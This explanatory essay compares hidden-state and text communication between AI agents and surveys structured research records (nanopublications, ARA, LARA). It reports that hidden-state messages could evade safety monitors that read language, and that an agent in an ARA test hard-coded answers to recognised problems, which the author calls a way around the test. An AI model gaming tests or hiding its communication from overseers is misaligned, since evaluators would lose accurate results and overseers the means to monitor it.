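Du and colleagues report that compression made communication up to 24 times faster, cutting the time from 9.19 seconds to 0.39. Both figures are for hidden states, the first for the full-length message and the second for a message of only eight hidden states. The researchers did not time text, and a plan of eight words would also be quick to write. With further training, eight hidden states took 0.20 seconds, but the receiver then completed 60.5% of unfamiliar tasks, slightly fewer than with no message.

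### How much a hidden state can carry

The usual argument for hidden states is about capacity. If a model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, choosing one conveys at most

$$\log_2 32{,}000 \approx 15 \text{ bits}$$

A hidden state with 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each takes up

$$2{,}560 \times 16 = 40{,}960 \text{ bits}$$

This is about 2,700 times as much. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of such methods, gives similar figures but notes that a message of many tokens can carry more than a single token can. A 300-token paragraph can carry up to 4,500 bits.

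A hidden state's storage size is only an upper limit on the information it carries. Recording a temperature to ten decimal places adds no information if the thermometer is accurate to one degree. A model computes its hidden state from the text it has read, so the same model reading the same text produces the same state, apart from rounding. After 100 tokens there are at most $32{,}000^{100}$ possible texts, so the state can convey at most about 1,500 bits about which one the model read. If the receiver is the same model and has the same text, the hidden state saves it some computation but gives it no new information.

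A better measure is how much a message helps its recipient. *Scaling Science* draws on a theory of "usable information", which asks how far data improve the predictions of a given kind of model. In simplified form, if $p$ is the probability the receiver gives to the right answer,

$$\text{usable information} = \log_2 p_{\text{with message}} - \log_2 p_{\text{without}}$$

averaged over many cases. Suppose a household robot has to choose among four equally likely places to look for some milk. If the word "fridge" makes it certain of the right one, the word is worth $0-(-2) = 2$ bits. If a hidden state raises the probability only from a quarter to a half, it is worth 1 bit, despite taking up 40,960.

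The same theory explains why changing the form of a message can help without adding data. A graph and its source table may show the same values, but the agent in Zhang's test could use the table better. So hidden states may still be a better form than text for some models, but this has to be shown by results rather than by the number of bits.

### Should AI systems stop using words with each other?

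*Scaling Science*, which appeared in November 2026, argues that scientific papers are written to persuade people and serve machines poorly. AI systems have to extract the evidence from the prose each time they use it, so the paper suggests that they could eventually exchange machine representations directly. This would require different models to share conventions for encoding scientific meaning, which is still difficult. For now, *Scaling Science* recommends giving each kind of data a suitable form, such as SMILES for small molecules, within a common structure. Du's group trained a Llama model to use hidden states from a Qwen model, and it did well on the household tasks, but this is still far from a convention that any laboratory's system could use.

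The main objection is that people could no longer read or contest the exchange. Suppose one agent's message leads another to drop a promising compound, and a chemist asks why. If the message is text, the chemist can find the sentence and dispute it, but a log of hidden states contains thousands of numbers for each position in the message. Another model could translate them into English, but the chemist would need to know whether the translation was faithful. Du and colleagues acknowledge that hidden-state messages make systems harder to debug and monitor, and could in theory bypass safety measures that work by reading language. Heidari and Mohseni's condition that scientists must be able to understand, defend and contest a claim would rule out such messages wherever the claim depends on what the agents told each other.

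Using text does not guarantee that people can read it. Rewarding a model only for correct results does not favour readable English. In 2025, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero mainly by rewarding correct answers, and the model's written reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance dropped slightly. Two agents that train together on results alone could drift further, using ordinary words in senses that only they share. A laboratory that wants readable messages has to reward readability or test for it, for example by checking whether a person or an unrelated model can act correctly on the message.

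Liu suggests that closely linked agents exchange hidden states for intermediate steps when speed matters and no user needs to see the message, and use natural language when people have to oversee the work. In a protein-design project, for example, the programs that generate and score 10,000 candidates could exchange coordinates or hidden states, because nobody would read 10,000 explanations. Making the ten chosen proteins in the laboratory takes money and people's time, so the scientists need the reasons for the choice in words, alongside a table of the scores.

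The team can't always predict which steps a person will need to judge. If all ten proteins fail, somebody will want to know why the system rejected the other 9,990. The team can prepare by saving the inputs to each step and making sure that the agents can repeat the step in text. The repeated run may not give the same reasons as the original, but if it selects very different proteins, the team knows that the hidden states made a difference it can't yet explain.

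## Keeping a structured record beside the text

A structured record is a research record divided into labelled parts that software can look up and check. A protein-design team that saves the inputs to each step already keeps a simple one, and can still explain its choices in English. Several designs for research records now combine structured records with ordinary prose. The simplest attaches a source to a single claim, and the most extensive would put a formal record behind every claim in science.

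### Publishing one claim at a time

A nanopublication is a single claim in a form that software can read, published together with its source. The claim consists of one or more triples, like those in a knowledge graph. Separate parts record where the claim came from and who made the entry. For the finding about sleep, a simplified version might look like this:

```
Claim:   (PKA, regulates, sleep–wake cycle)
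Source:  experiments on mice that lacked particular genes
Entry:   who wrote this record, and when
```

This adds the evidence that the six triples discussed earlier lacked. Somebody who collects every nanopublication about PKA can follow each one to its source and leave out those they distrust. But the claim still omits the competition between the two enzymes. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) also objects that nanopublications lack the code needed to repeat the work.

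### The four layers of ARA

Their alternative, from April 2026, is the Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA), a folder of linked files meant mainly for AI agents. An agent could turn the folder into a paper, slides or a conversation for people. Suppose a new classification method scores 0.74 on a test set and the existing one scores 0.71. The four layers might contain:

| Layer | What it holds | For the new method |
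|---|---|---|
| Scientific logic | Claims, what would refute each one, and plans for experiments | "The new method is more accurate", refuted if the lead disappears in repeated runs |
| Code | Programs, and every setting with the reason for it | The training code, and why the team chose that learning rate |
| Exploration graph | Questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction | "The lead vanished on a different kind of test data" |
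| Evidence | Exact results and logs | 0.71, 0.74 and the score of every run |

Each claim links to the experiment that tests it, and the experiment links to the raw results, so software can check that no link is broken. Because the results are in their own layer, an agent that tries to reproduce the work can be given the methods without them, so it can't copy the expected numbers.

Much of ARA is in ordinary English. Liu and colleagues kept an ARA of their own project, and one of the dead ends it records is an attempt to make notes on failures easier for agents to find by removing surplus code. The attempt failed, and the entry explains this in sentences labelled "hypothesis", "failure mode" and "lesson". ARA therefore differs from a paper partly in using organised text instead of narrative, and an ARA that works well is not evidence against using natural language.

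ARA's style rules are more worrying. They remove hedges to save space and instead give a claim a status such as "hypothesis", "testing" or "supported". A short list of labels can't replace every "may", "probably" and "in our hands".

A second record can also come to disagree with the first. The exploration graph has 114 entries according to the main index of the team's own ARA but 94 according to the text of the paper, presumably because the project continued after the text was written. This discrepancy is harmless, but a similar one in a drug dose could be harmful.

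### What the tests of ARA measured

Liu and colleagues first estimated how much papers leave out. Experts had already listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers. The papers fully specified 45.4% of these, partly specified 50.2% and omitted 4.4%. The most common gap was a missing hyperparameter, a setting that researchers choose before training. A language model assigned these labels using only the papers. Fifteen of the papers came with public code, which may supply some of the missing details.

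The team then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer 450 questions, either from an ARA or from the conventional material. For the 23 papers, that meant the paper and any public code. Another seven projects had no published paper, so the agent got the code and an AI-written account in the style of one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Questions about | Number | Conventional material | ARA |
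|---|---|---|---|
| Main contents of the 23 papers | 230 | 89.8 | 96.7 |
| Main contents of the seven other projects | 70 | 51.4 | 92.1 |
| Settings and other details in the 23 papers | 115 | 67.8 | 92.6 |
| Failed attempts in the seven other projects | 35 | 15.7 | 81.4 |
| All | 450 | 72.4 | 93.7 |

The overall rise from 72.4% to 93.7% reflects both better organisation and more information. The team built the ARAs for the 23 papers partly from the experts' list of requirements, and the other seven partly from transcripts of earlier attempts. The agents with conventional material had neither the list nor the transcripts, so they could hardly answer questions about failures. In the first row, where the papers contained the answers, ARA gained only 6.9 points. That row has about half the questions but accounts for only about a sixth of the total gain.

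In a second test, agents tried to reproduce results from 15 of the papers. They averaged 57.4% with the paper and code and 64.4% with the ARA when harder tasks counted for more. A plain average of the 15 papers' scores gives a smaller gap, 56.0% against 61.6%. This test has a bigger flaw, because the ARAs were based partly on the list from which a judge took the grading requirements, although the researchers hid the expected numbers.

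A fairer test would give the other agent the same extra details as unorganised notes. If ARA still did better, the structure would explain the difference. Even without that test, the results suggest that settings and failures are worth recording in some form.

### When recorded failures hold an agent back

Liu and colleagues also gave agents eight hours to improve on a reference solution to each of five open-ended tasks. One agent had an ARA that included earlier agents' failures, and the other had a paper-style account of the solution. The agent with the ARA made a useful start sooner on all five tasks and finished ahead on three.

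One task was to repair a language model whose table for turning words into numbers had been scrambled. After 19 minutes, the agent without the record of failures tried to recover the table's original order and gave up. At 350 minutes it tried again, apparently having forgotten the first attempt. The agent with the ARA never tried this approach, because the ARA listed it as a dead end.

On another task, speeding up a calculation on a graphics chip, the record seems to have held the agent back. The agent with the ARA led at first but then kept to the design recommended in the record. The other agent noticed that the input numbers would fit into 8 bits each, rewrote the program to exploit this, and finished ahead. When the researchers used the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead, the agent with the ARA won both this task and the other one it had lost. Liu and colleagues conclude that a record is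 most useful to an agent that couldn't find the ideas alone. Each combination was run only once, so some of this may be luck.

They suggest labelling each failure with the model that failed, so that a more capable successor can give that failure less weight. A laboratory could likewise record who tried a method and with what equipment. A report that a method didn't work is much more useful if it also says that one student tried it for an afternoon.

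Agents can also pick up shortcuts from a record. In a third task, agents had to build a program that used GPT-3.5 to write solutions to 165 programming problems. An earlier agent had written some answers by hand and made its program return them whenever it recognised a problem. The agent with the ARA settled on this trick within ten minutes and won, while its rival took more than six hours to find it. Nothing in the record discouraged the trick. Liu and colleagues count this result in ARA's favour, but to me the trick looks more like a way around the test than a better use of GPT-3.5.

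### How LARA follows an argument

An ARA can hold a claim and a failed experiment side by side without stating whether the failure counts against the claim. He and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Natural Language*, introduced LARA in September 2026 to make that relationship explicit. (Jiachen Liu also led the work on ARA.)

In LARA, each claim pairs an English sentence with a formal statement. Each piece of evidence has a source and a label such as "observed" or "assumed". An argument connects evidence to a claim through a named type of inference, and each type comes with critical questions. For a controlled experiment, these might be whether the researchers assigned treatments at random, whether the sample was large enough, and whether the effect holds elsewhere. An argument that leaves a mandatory question open is incomplete and can't support anything. An attack is an objection to either the evidence,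 the conclusion or the step between them.

A small program, the checker, then works out which arguments survive. For any set $S$ of accepted arguments, it computes

$$F(S) = \{a : \text{some member of } S \text{ attacks each attacker of } a\}$$

The checker starts with no accepted arguments and applies $F$ until nothing changes. Suppose argument A supports a claim, B objects to A, and C answers B. The first pass accepts C, which has no attackers. The second also accepts A, because C attacks its only attacker. B is rejected because C, an accepted argument, attacks it. If there is no C, and A and B only attack each other, the checker leaves both undecided.

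Each claim then gets one of four statuses:

| Status | Meaning | What the author could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | At least one complete argument survives | Look for objections that nobody has entered |
| Defeated | Complete arguments exist, but accepted objections defeat them all | Answer an objection, or narrow the claim |
| Contested | No supporting argument is accepted, but at least one is undecided | Find evidence that breaks the tie |
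| Gap | There is no complete argument | Supply what is missing |

Reviewers often don't clearly distinguish a "gap", which needs more support from the author, from a "defeated" claim, which needs a reply.

The statuses can also separate real disagreements from apparent ones. Suppose two papers reach opposite conclusions about which of two ways of shrinking a neural network is more accurate. If both papers concern the same setting and each argument attacks the other, both claims are contested. If the settings differ, the claims don't conflict and both can be justified. A person still has to decide whether two settings count as the same.

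### Why 0.74 may not beat 0.71

The scores 0.71 and 0.74 come from He and Liu's own example. It has two claims, one that 0.71 is less than 0.74, and one that the new method improves accuracy on a kind of data called D. The table compares two versions of the record:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the effect holds outside D | Missing | Added |
| Failure after a shift in the data | Recorded, but not as an attack | Declared as an attack |
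| "0.71 is less than 0.74" | Justified | Justified |
| "The new method improves accuracy on D" | Gap | Defeated |

In the first version, a mandatory question about the argument for improvement is unanswered, so the claim is not fully supported. The second version includes an answer, which completes the argument, but it also records the failed experiment as an attack on the inference. The attack does not affect the arithmetic, because no shift in the data can change which number is larger.

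One could fairly object that the claim is only about D, so a failure on other data shouldn't defeat it. He and Liu acknowledge that they chose rules that require evidence from outside D. Without that requirement, the first version's argument would be complete and the claim justified. "Defeated" therefore means that the case for the claim fails under the chosen rules, and the claim may still be true.

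He and Liu also say that the checker doesn't show that the formal statement matches the English sentence, much as Lean can't check the prose beside a proof. The checker also doesn't show that a measurement is accurate. If someone typed 0.74 when the real score was 0.47, it would still certify that 0.71 is less than 0.74. LARA can copy a stored number into the sentence automatically, which keeps the two consistent, but both will be wrong if the stored number is.

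### King's formal record for every claim

King proposes that scientists routinely keep formal records, pairing a human-readable record with a machine-readable one. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, the machine-readable record for a claim should identify the hypothesis, the evidence, any deductions and simulations, the experiments and the reasons for choosing them, the analyses, and how the results changed the system's beliefs. It should also distinguish human contributions from machine ones and include the remaining uncertainty.

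To cover the existing literature, software would have to extract claims, evidence and protocols from papers and connect them to models and data in a formal knowledge base. King lists reliable extraction as a milestone not yet reached. The knowledge base would keep disagreements and negative results instead of replacing them with one current answer.

King also wants probabilities for rival hypotheses, which LARA's statuses don't provide. If two trials pass the question about sample size, LARA treats a claim that rests on 200 patients the same as one that rests on 20,000. Probabilities can express the difference, but somebody has to estimate how likely each result would be under each hypothesis. A biologist may see that an experiment lacked a control but be unable to say by how much that weakens the result. LARA seems better suited to recording that kind of objection, while probabilities seem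 better for weighing several sound but imperfect experiments.

### Who writes the records

Formal records have usually failed because writing them cost too much, as Project Halo found. Liu and colleagues want AI to do the writing. At the end of each working session, their Live Research Manager reads the conversation between a scientist and a coding agent. It picks out decisions, experiments and dead ends, and labels each as coming from the scientist or the AI. An AI suggestion stays labeled as the AI's until the scientist explicitly confirms it.

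Somebody should read what the manager writes, so Liu and colleagues are too optimistic when they describe the approach as adding no documentation work. For example, the manager can treat an observation as settled if the scientist changes the subject and doesn't return to it within five turns, even though the scientist may have forgotten it.

The manager also needs a coding agent present throughout the project. It can't record what a biologist does at the bench unless somebody enters it. For finished work, a second tool builds an ARA from the paper and other files, but it can't recover a setting that none of them contains. Researchers may also not want to share every dead end with competitors, and ARA does not yet have detailed controls over who can see the exploration graph.

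LARA's checker takes less than a thousandth of a second on a typical small record, so nearly all the work is in encoding the argument. He and Liu encoded their first three case studies by hand. In a larger trial, a machine encoded 60 claims from 27 research records, and the checker classed 48 as gaps, nine as justified and three as defeated. The machine may have missed evidence, or the rules may have been too strict, so the result doesn't show that four-fifths of the research was unsupported. A second machine pass assigned the same claim type as the first in 14 of 18 cases, and a human review was still pending.

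The recorded failures also yielded few objections, since only four of the 194 dead ends were candidates for challenging a claim. The others were mostly options that the researchers had rejected. Knowing about these may help the next team plan its work, but it doesn't undermine the published result.

Software can do some of the checking too. Liu and colleagues planted 115 errors in 23 ARAs and had an AI auditor look for them. It caught all 23 claims that cited a nonexistent experiment, but only five of the 23 experiments that pointed to a nonexistent claim. An ordinary program could find every broken link of either kind. The auditor also rounded its average grade up past the acceptance threshold for 17 of the 23 ARAs, so its list of problems is more useful than its grades.

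It is much less clear whether working scientists benefit. All the readers in the ARA tests were AI agents, and He and Liu report no test of LARA with scientists. The nearest evidence comes from the tools for exploring proofs and for questioning an agent about its research, which helped people give better answers and notice planted errors. But people used those tools through an easy-to-use interface instead of reading the record directly. A direct test would give scientists the same information either as a paper or as an ARA, then compare how long they take to find a setting, spot an error and plan the next experiment.

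### Deciding what to structure

Until somebody runs such a test, a laboratory can use a rough calculation. Structuring an item is worthwhile when

$$n \times s > w + u$$

where $n$ is the number of times somebody will look it up, $s$ is the time saved each time, $w$ is the time needed to write and check the entry, and $u$ is the time needed to keep it current. If a drug dose takes two minutes to enter and saves five minutes per search, it pays for itself at the first use. A formal argument that takes three hours and saves half an hour per reader needs more than six readers. (These times are made up.) A costly mistake that the entry would prevent also counts in its favour.

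In practice, a team could proceed like this, with Robin's work on ripasudil as the example:

1. Save what nobody can reconstruct later, as the work happens. This includes raw data, code, settings and dates. The doses of ripasudil and Y-27632 belong in labelled fields, and so does the version of the analysis behind each estimate of the drug's effect.
2. Pick out the claims that other people will build on. Give each one a sentence, a link to its evidence, and a result that would count against it. Robin's hypotheses about cells and about patients need separate entries.
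3. Record the failures that somebody else would be tempted to repeat, along with the conditions and how hard the team tried.
4. Formalise an argument only if a decision depends on it, people are likely to dispute it, and they can agree in advance on what counts as an objection. The step from cultured cells to a clinical trial might qualify. Have a second person compare each formal statement with its sentence.
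5. Leave the rest as prose, including why the question matters, first descriptions of something new, and interpretations that are still changing.
6. Give the record to a person or an agent from outside the project, and ask them to repeat one result and explain one rejected option. If they have to ask for a missing detail, add a field for it. If nobody ever uses a field, stop filling it in.
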